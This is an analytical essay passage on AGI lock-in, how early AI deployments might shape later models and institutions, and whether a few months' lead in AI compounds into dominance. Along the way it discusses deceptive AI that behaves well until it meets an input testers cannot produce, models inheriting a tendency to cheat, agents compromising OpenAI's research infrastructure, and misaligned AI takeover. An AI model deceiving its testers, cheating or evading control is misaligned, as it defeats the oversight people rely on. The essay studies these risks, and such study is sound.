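Writing made it much easier to hand down values, but it leaves a lot out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they had never heard of. A stored AGI could answer such questions, because its makers could spend as long as they liked taking it through difficult cases beforehand.

Keeping the stored copy intact is the easiest part. Suppose an institution has several copies of the weights, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in any year. Once a year it compares them, trusts the majority and repairs the rest. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. With fifteen copies it is about 6 in 10 trillion, or less than one in a million over a million years. Error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less duplication. Engineers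 can also protect calculations by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that for a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one city, so the copies have to be far apart, and even then a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Error correction also preserves mistakes in the original, so if the makers gave the system a slightly wrong goal, all fifteen copies will have that goal.

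### Getting AI systems to pursue the goal, and to keep pursuing it

The second claim assumes that somebody has solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than developers do today. AI at about the human level would be enough, and its values would only have to be close to those of its makers. Without rivals, the institution could also use very slow and expensive methods. But it would gain this last advantage only after it had won. A developer has to align its systems while it is still competing, so it faces the harder version first.

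Even a system that starts out aligned could drift, because it has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with the habits and concepts it uses for everything else, as human values seem to be, new experience could change them. A goal such as preserving democracy also depends on how the system interprets "democracy", which could shift as the world changes.

The proposed remedy is to keep returning to the original system. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution loads several fresh copies of it, briefs each one differently and has them discuss the decision. If they disagree only because they heard the arguments in a different order, something irrelevant is affecting their judgement. For everyday work, the institution can reset its systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones.

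A majority vote protects well against random drift. If each of fifteen systems has an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about 1 in 30,000. But a vote doesn't protect against an argument that persuades all fifteen. The institution could then show a summary of the new reasoning to copies that have not been through it, and see whether they recognise the reasoning as a betrayal of the goal. If that didn't settle the matter, the institution could keep its systems away from the argument. At the extreme, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

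Deliberate deception is harder to rule out. A system might behave well until it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Ordinary tests would never reveal this, so Finnveden and colleagues also rely on close supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, and on future tools for examining a system's internal workings. They are somewhat less certain of this part than of their arguments about storage and outside threats, which they consider solid.

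Current models provide a little evidence about drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of AI agents with assigned values and compared each agent's position in its first two conversations with its position over all of them. The model that drifted most, Gemma-4-E4B, did so in 6.4% of cases by a strict criterion and 2.4% by a lenient one. These rates are far too high for a system meant to keep its values for a million years without resets, but they are low for systems that nobody designed to be stable. The agents' final positions also differed from their assigned profiles, and a common shift was towards what the study classes as "survival" values. It may therefore be harder to give a system the intended values than to keep its values stable.

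Another objection is that moral reflection may lead all minds to the same goal, so an institution that reflects would adopt that goal whatever its founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this would defeat their claim for philosophically ambitious institutions. The claim would still hold for institutions that refuse to reflect. If the objection is right, founders can preserve unusual values only by preventing their institution from reflecting, which a fanatic may be willing to do.

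### Preventing disruption

History seems to be evidence against long-term lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec Empire fell after about a century. MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change, and compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest. The analogy shows only that the objection is inconclusive. It is more useful to ask what brought earlier regimes down and whether AGI would remove those causes.

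Finnveden and colleagues list four causes of institutional change: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They then assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have no foreign rivals, its AI systems would not age, and it would be so far ahead that no invention could plausibly let a powerless faction overtake it.

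Rebellions usually succeed because some of the regime's own supporters join them or stand aside. In 1991, Soviet coup plotters ordered the special forces unit Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building. Its commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses this example to show how much can depend on the people who carry out orders. Loyal AI soldiers would not refuse such orders or join a rebellion.

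This matters much more than the ruler's lifespan. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which the researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. Both can be right, since a regime can outlast its leader and still change its ideas.

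A dominant institution might eventually be able to afford to have AI watch everyone. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost $10 an hour, or almost $90,000 a year. At that price, one AI guard for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the annual cost per person would be under $2,500 after twenty years, and a world with AGI might be far richer. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. They are less sure about hacking, since a highly centralised world could have weaknesses that a decentralised one lacks.

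Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and an AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The paper's firmest conclusion is that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. The paper also judges that stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

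The argument depends heavily on dominance, and *AGI and Lock-in* does not try to show that anyone will achieve it. Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his own case in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in many of the missing steps, but its argument is still hard to test because nobody has built the machines and institutions it describes.

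### Whether anyone would want to

Finnveden and colleagues think people would have selfish reasons to take the first steps toward lock-in, even if almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they themselves could never change. If AGI speeds up research and politics, a single year could bring as much upheaval as a decade does now, and leaders who wanted to survive to old age would need a much more stable society. Once they had set up treaties with central enforcement and constant vetting of AI systems, extending that stability might take little extra effort.

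MacAskill notes that rulers have often tried to eliminate competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Given cases like this, some rulers would probably use AGI for the same purpose if they had it. But these cases don't show that the people in charge when AGI arrives would do so, which is one reason it matters who those people are.

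A more abstract argument is that lock-in will happen eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and never leaves it, society will almost certainly end up in one. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability that it has not yet entered one is 37% after a thousand years and about 0.005% after ten thousand. This argument gives little support to premise 1, which requires lock-in within a short period. Expecting lock-in at some point in the next ten thousand years is no particular reason to launch a product sooner.

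Some people who want stability have good motives. A society that wants to guarantee democracy or basic rights for a very long time has to prevent anyone from abolishing them, and permanently preventing tyranny also requires lasting institutions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that allow change only through a few approved channels, such as voting or moral reflection. These would need some of the same tools as a dictatorship, including loyal AI enforcement. Citizens would have to trust that the channels stayed open, and they could no longer overthrow the government if the channels closed.

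### Other ways in which the future could settle

MacAskill describes several further mechanisms, some of which need no world government. Three of them give people more control over what comes after them:

- **Very long lives.** A ruler who does not age, or who runs on a computer, need not hand over power. If Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.
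- **Designed successors.** People will choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and may one day choose those of their children. A dictator would not need secret police if his subjects approved of him by design. Even a free society could stop its own moral progress by building its current opinions into the next generation.
- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could ever make him doubt.

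Other changes would leave fewer things to upset the existing order. At technological maturity, when civilisation has discovered more or less everything it can, no new invention will topple those in charge. If defending territory becomes much easier than conquering it, several powers could keep their shares indefinitely, so the first allocation of star systems would have a lasting effect. A first come, first served rule would benefit the most powerful groups, while an auction would benefit the richest. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast probes to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies, so settlement could begin surprisingly early.

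MacAskill offers these mechanisms in answer to the wash-out objection. Many people who accept this objection but make an exception for extinction also want to prevent an AI takeover. But AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who regards this as a lasting loss already believes that we can predict that one long-lived civilisation would be worse than another. It is hard to see why we couldn't also compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. This is a good reply to people who make that exception, but a more thorough sceptic could refuse to judge either case. MacAskill would then have to rely on the mechanisms themselves.

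### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime can work up to permanent control without having the technology for it when it first takes power. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make themselves very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders can also widen their control over time, perhaps securing only their own positions at first and fixing particular laws later.

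How well this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each period, and each period is twice as long as the last. Lasting more than a million years takes seventeen periods, and their chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. If the chance of failure instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Even in the first case, the risk per year has to halve with every period, which few historical regimes have managed for long.

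Escape velocity matters for the argument about timing because the most important event could come long before the technology that makes its result permanent. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity. His example is the American founders, whose liberal values have lasted for 250 years with modifications, and could last far longer if the United States won a race to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on them. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes a hopeful counterpart, in which a short period of reflection leads to longer ones. A deployment that gave its owner only ten secure years could therefore still matter a great deal.

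### How an early deployment could have a lasting effect

An AI-enforced constitution would reflect the people and systems in place when an institution became dominant. A model released several years earlier would affect the constitution only if the model's influence lasted until then. Later models might acquire its traits through training, its developers might keep using the goals they wrote for it, or its release might affect who holds power at that time.

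Inheritance through training is the easiest of these to study. In *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, James Tillman describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and train later models on it. That reasoning may also pass on the earlier model's tendencies. In one experiment he cites, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat, discarded every attempt in which it did cheat, and trained another model on the rest. The second model still picked up the tendency to cheat.

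Alex Cloud and colleagues found an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model that has been told to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts to prefer owls as well. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it very uneven. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, students based on the model Qwen named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with 0.06% for a control group. But with some animals, students came to like the teacher's favourite less, and another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

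Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give a reason to discount these results. LoRA is a training method that saves computation by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and learning a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the instructions that came before each question. In one set of tests, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in 13% when given none, close to the 9% measured before training. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their replication doesn't answer this criticism. In both studies, the student and teacher also started as copies of the same model, whereas a company's next generation may be trained from scratch. I don't expect much of an early model's character to reach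 its distant successors this way.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how traits change over successive generations of models. They gave a model a trait, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, trained a second model on its answers, trained a third on the second's, and so on. Traits mostly faded or stayed about the same, and with enough data one lasted for at least twenty rounds. Traits rarely grew stronger; in the version that used free-form documents, this happened in 12 of 270 trials. The exception was training that rewarded a model for preferring its predecessor's answers to the original model's. With this method, traits reliably grew stronger if each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly did not if each round started afresh.

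The researchers find the lack of growth reassuring, and it is good news for safety. But Premise 2 requires only that traits last, and twenty rounds is a long time in a field where companies release several models a year. On the other hand, each new model in the main experiments learned only from its predecessor's output, and nobody tried to remove the trait. Real developers add much other data and can train against traits they don't want.

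A case from OpenAI's products shows how a model can inherit an unintended habit from earlier models, and how a developer can correct it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, for which training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it had used to train GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone identified the cause. The company removed the reward, filtered the data and told GPT-5.5's coding version to avoid the subject. It published its explanation about five months after first investigating the habit. The word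 "goblin" is unusually easy to spot, and a subtler habit, such as a slight tendency to defer to authority, could go unnoticed for much longer.

Later models also learn from what people write about earlier ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied how much text about AI its models saw, and whether that text described AI behaving well or badly. Models that saw extra text about well-behaved AI gave few misaligned answers, whichever stage of training the text came in. So a notorious early model could harm its successors' behaviour, but developers can counteract this by adding better examples. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that when models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, clarity, curiosity and honesty kept appearing in every model, starting with the first rewrite. But rewriting instructions doesn't change a model's weights, so this is evidence about how stable one model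 is, rather than about what it passes on to later models.

### Goals written for early models

Developers also publish documents describing how their models should behave, and present them as provisional. OpenAI says its document looks up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to change its constitution for Claude in important ways. Tillman thinks such documents will last longer than their writers intend. Changing one means getting many teams to agree again, adapting the training process and giving up rules that billions of conversations have tested. Customers may also have built software that relies on a model refusing certain requests.

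His most worrying scenario is a burst of recursive self-improvement in which AI capabilities double every week for two or three months. Staff would be making urgent decisions all day, and it would be easiest to leave the existing document alone. They might not trust an AI system to rewrite it, since a misaligned one could sabotage it. Rules written for a chatbot might then govern something far more capable than any person.

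This is probably the most plausible way for an early choice to matter, but it gives a developer little reason to release a model sooner. The document in use when the burst begins is the one that matters, and the developer can improve it until then. Tillman recommends writing and testing alternatives in advance so a company can switch quickly. This would make the developer's early choices less binding and take fairly little effort.

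Competition may also erode early choices. MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that customers, armies and governments will demand certain behaviour, and that companies refusing to supply it may lose out. They reply that these pressures leave companies some choice, especially over how AI behaves in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis, which the market hardly ever tests. Public expectations could also settle in more than one way. People used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with anything legal, while people used to obedient tools may resent one that objects. The first widely used systems would have the most influence on these expectations, though public attitudes to nuclear power and facial recognition have changed a great deal since those technologies were new.

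### Whoever holds power at the time

An early deployment could have a larger effect by helping to determine who sets up a lasting institution. The system's owner might gain money or military strength, which may or may not grow into dominance. The behaviour of the deployed systems matters too. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI system to build a regiment that is loyal only to him. One system follows the instruction because no rule forbids it, while another refuses and reports him. If the coup would succeed with the system's help, the developer's written guidelines for the system could determine who rules the country.

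Tillman also argues that if everyone knows AI systems are impartial between political leaders, a government that demands a loyal one visibly breaks a norm, and voters or customers may punish it. Without that norm, the same demand might attract little attention. A careful developer could help establish the norm by deploying early, which is a better reason for haste than the hope that its model's traits will survive for centuries. But the norm protects people only while leaders need their approval, and an institution with loyal AI soldiers would not need that approval.

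## Whether a lead in AI turns into lasting control

A ruler with loyal AI soldiers might keep power for a very long time, but would first have to get so far ahead that nobody could interfere. Premise 3 of the case for deploying early is that whoever leads has an outsized say in the result. This premise needs an argument that a lead of a few months can grow that large.

### What makes a lead decisive

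The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as such an advantage depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to be safe from every later attack.

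The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it did not come to rule the world. It had a handful of bombs at first, and it spent part of those four years proposing international control of atomic energy. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says the plan would have secured American dominance for a generation, and that it collapsed because Stalin realised the West could outvote him. The article also reports Bostrom's view that an AI system might be less restrained than a government. An AI system might be willing to stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, a bet most people would refuse.

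Other kinds of lead are much weaker. A company can lose a commercial lead as quickly as Sony lost the market for video recorders. A lead on benchmarks matters here only if the scores reflect an ability to do things that bring power, such as breaking into military networks or running factories.

### How a few months become a large multiple

Suppose that AI capability doubles every *T* months and that a follower is on the same path as the leader, *L* months behind. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable. A six-month lead gives these multiples:

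| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

These ratios stay the same as long as the doubling time does. If growth accelerates, they increase. In a simple case, capability is proportional to 1/(*t*\* − *t*), which grows without limit as time *t* approaches some date *t*\*. A leader who is ahead by time *L* is then 1 + *L*/(*t*\* − *t*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, that is 1.5 times a year before the date, 7 times a month before, and over 180 times a day before.

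Real growth must eventually slow. If capability levels off, the follower reaches the leader's level six months after the leader did, and the ratio of their capabilities returns to 1. Even an enormous advantage in capability is therefore temporary, unless the leader uses it to stop the follower or to take something the follower cannot get back.

AI capability also has no natural unit. Researchers often measure it in "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. A country with 64 times its rival's effective compute does not necessarily have 64 times the military strength, or even a better army.

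For a short lead to produce dominance, recursive self-improvement probably has to be strong enough that each month of lead gives a large advantage in capability. The leader's methods must leak slowly, and the leader needs computing power that its rivals lack. It also needs a way to turn better AI into military or economic power before they catch up.

### How far apart developers and countries are

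Benchmark scores broadly support Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI used such scores to estimate in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, including American ones such as Meta's Llama, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

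These estimates rely on models that the public can test, so a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research may be further ahead than it looks, and so may one of its rivals. Publishing weights shortens the gap for countries that train no frontier models. If a good open-weight model follows the frontier by three months, such a country can run models that are about three months behind, even though its ability to build them may be many years behind.

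How much a lead of several months matters depends on the pace of research. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), draws on work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimated that better software alone was doubling effective compute about every six months. They thought automating AI research could make this three to six times as fast. At the original pace, a seven-month lead would give a developer about 2.2 times as much effective compute as its rival from software alone. The advantage would be about 11 times at triple the pace and 128 times at six times the pace.

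### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best outside evidence on the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

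The estimate is quite uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

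If the doubling time fell in proportion to the speed-up, a twofold speed-up would shorten it from six months to three, and a six-month lead would amount to a factor of 4. A factor of 64 would require a sixfold speed-up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, so the factor of 4 could soon be out of date.

The more dramatic numbers in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, mostly measure activity. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Yet people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examines where the agents remain uneven. According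 to Udinmwen's report on it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Unevenness like this limits the total speed-up. Suppose agents take over 80% of the work and do it ten times as fast, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. The whole process then takes 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only make it five times as fast. The remaining 20% can include waiting for experiments, which need computing power however many AI researchers there are.

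Google DeepMind was more sceptical. Its safety report for a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found in October that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI had automated some parts of it. However, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November. Both statements can be true, because the term as used there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can improve a model without making the whole process much faster. The safety report is better evidence on speed because it addresses that question directly.

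Differences in how much each company speeds up matter as much as the average speedup. If every frontier company doubles its pace, the lead in months stays the same, but each month represents twice as much progress. If only the leader doubles its pace, its lead grows over a year by twelve months of progress at its rivals' speed. The reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use different methods, so nobody can yet tell which is happening.

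### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. In ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But AGI would let a country turn output into more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to pay for still more workers. A larger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

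In Forethought's simplest model, output is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the speed of growth. If one economy starts twice as large as another, and *k* is set so that the larger one's output would become infinite after 20 years, the ratio of their outputs is (40 − *t*)/(20 − *t*). It begins at 2 and reaches 3 after ten years, 5 after fifteen and 21 after nineteen.

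Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States might pass that threshold. A rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, when its share grew eightfold, would take the United States to about 70%. (This works only if the eightfold rise is in its output relative to the rest of the world's, which would go from one to three to eight to three.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

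No country makes everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade would be very expensive. For example, the United States would have to work out how to build the chip-making machines it gets from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought replies that if every country's output fell by two thirds, the leader would still have more than half of the world's output. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually. A country whose output doubles every year or faster soon recovers from such losses.

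A bloc might also hesitate to abandon its partners because its members can see that the bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later abandon the remaining 25. Forethought finds this risk only moderately worrying, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

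A country could make a temporary economic lead permanent by taking control of resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay ahead even after everyone else had copied its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of these resources, but a country that already had 90% could keep that share.

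Forethought considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then need to build more physical capital than the rest of the world has, which is roughly $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that just after AGI, doubling would take about a year, and at that rate $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. The author later judged success more likely, reasoning that a burst of software progress would come before the building began.

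### When a small lead compounds in RAND's model

Sytsma reaches a similar possibility with a model in which two blocs differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Better AI encourages wider use, and wider use teaches developers how to improve the AI. Leaving out hardware and capital, write *x* for the gap in technology and *z* for the gap in deployment:

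rate of change of *x* = −*ax* + *βz*

rate of change of *z* = *ρx* − *bz*

Imitation shrinks the two gaps at rates *a* and *b*, while *β* and *ρ* measure how strongly each gap widens the other. A small lead grows if *βρ* is greater than *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2 a year, *ab* is 0.04. The lead then fades if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because *βρ* is only 0.01. If both are 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though neither gap would widen by itself.

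Sytsma ran the full model thousands of times with head starts of 3 to 24 months. About a fifth of the runs returned to parity, whatever the head start. When capital could move quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached a 100-fold income gap within twenty years, compared with 62% of runs with a 24-month head start. In the runs that diverged more slowly, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after twenty years.

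These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's unknown quantities, so they are not forecasts. About 96% of the 100-fold gaps arose in runs with an intelligence explosion, in which a technology gap widens by itself. Sytsma sampled the rate at which this happens evenly between −0.30 and 0.50 a year, so more than 60% of the runs assumed an explosion from the start. In the model, the speeds of self-improvement and copying largely determine the outcome.

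### Copying, theft and computing power

Forethought considers copying the most convincing objection to its own argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by copying and improving on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on an answer, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a model can also train their own models on its answers. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

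Spies can also shorten a lead. The first Soviet nuclear bomb was a close copy of a stolen American design. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects theft to become much harder once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know the important secrets and a company can easily stop its AI systems from leaking. OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure gives some reason to doubt that stopping leaks will be easy.

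A government that wanted to keep its lead would also have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad. AI is more valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are in other countries. In Forethought's example, American AI systems advise German workers on how to build better robots in German factories. Both sides profit, but the robots are in Germany and can build more robots there. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent its technology from spreading in this way. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc outgrowing authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips.

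Chips are harder to copy than ideas. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%, though the dataset covered only a small part of the world total. Even if a Chinese company learned an American method immediately, it might still lack the chips to use it on the same scale. This advantage helps the United States as a country much more than it helps any one American company, since several have enormous data centres.

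### Why invention may matter less than adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise to economic leadership mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, rather than by inventing them first. These are technologies that many industries can use, such as electricity and computers. He thinks that spreading them takes decades and a broad supply of ordinary engineers and technicians.

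In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, and had some of the best scientists. But the United States became the leading economic power, which Ding credits to American industry's adoption of machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by wide training in mechanical engineering. A century later, many Americans feared that Japan's success in computer chips and consumer electronics would make it the leading economy, but Japan then fell behind in spreading computers through other industries.

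If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead at the frontier matters much less than how well hospitals, factories and ministries use AI over the next thirty years. That would weaken premise 3 considerably. A careful country could let a rival release the first version of a system, learn from its mistakes, and still gain more from the technology in the end.

Ding's cases are a limited guide to AGI. A shortage of skilled people slowed the adoption of earlier technologies such as electric motors. That shortage might disappear with an AI system that can do any job, because it could install itself, redesign the factory and teach the staff. A lead at the frontier would then become an advantage in adoption too. Building machines and changing laws would still take time, so Ding's argument is strongest for AI that falls short of AGI and for the first years after AGI arrives.

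### What rivals and factories could do to a lead

Forethought sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. That possibility is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt at dominance, first with cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Nuclear-armed states that expected to become powerless could also threaten nuclear attack.

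RAND's simulations give such states a reason to act early. Sytsma tested policies for a follower to adopt after the leader's income had reached five times its own. The strongest policy, which restricted the leader's technology, hardware and reinvestment, prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12% of runs with an intelligence explosion, compared with 93% of runs without one. A government that believed an explosion was coming would have to decide whether to act before the gap was obvious, with a high risk of attacking over a false alarm.

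Building AI infrastructure takes much longer than most leads last. Sytsma cites 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. New power stations and electricity lines also take years. Unless AI makes construction far faster, a developer with a six-month lead would lose it before finishing any of these projects.

A military route might need less industry, because a leader could try to disable its rivals' weapons or take over their computer networks without outproducing them. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that much thinking about AI policy assumes a sufficiently large lead allows world domination, and proposes examining the plausibility of each route separately. This is sensible because different routes have different obstacles. Cyberattacks might work within days, but a rival that keeps its nuclear weapons off the internet could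 still retaliate.

### When the leader cannot control its own AI

Both Sytsma's model and Forethought's argument concern a leader whose AI does what the leader wants. Sytsma states that the results depend on avoiding alignment failures and loss of control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes a takeover by misaligned AI as a possible outcome of building AGI. If that happens, the leader has gained nothing from the lead and may only have made the takeover happen sooner.

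This objection is most serious if AI systems improve themselves rapidly, which is also when a lead matters most. Rapid self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into a large advantage, but it also gives people less time to check each new system before it helps build the next. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers from this acceleration and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

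Even a leader that cares only about power has to consider the risk of losing control of its AI. Suppose that moving as fast as possible gives it a 50% chance of keeping control and, if it does, a 70% chance of becoming dominant. Its overall chance of dominance is 35%. If moving more slowly raises the chance of keeping control to 80% but lowers the chance of then becoming dominant to 50%, its overall chance rises to 40%. With some other numbers, moving fast would be the better strategy, and a leader might also gain a great deal from weaker systems that it can still control. But it would have to stop improving them before they became too capable to control, and a rival close behind would make stopping harder.

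## Models of a race in which safety costs speed

A developer that wants to stop before its AI becomes too capable to control has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes such guesses explicit. Researchers use most of the models below to find a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice, but which can still be bad for everyone.

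### The model of 2013

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a short model on which much later work builds. It assumes that the first true AI will be extremely powerful, and works as follows:

- There are *n* teams. Chance gives each one a capability *c*, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely.
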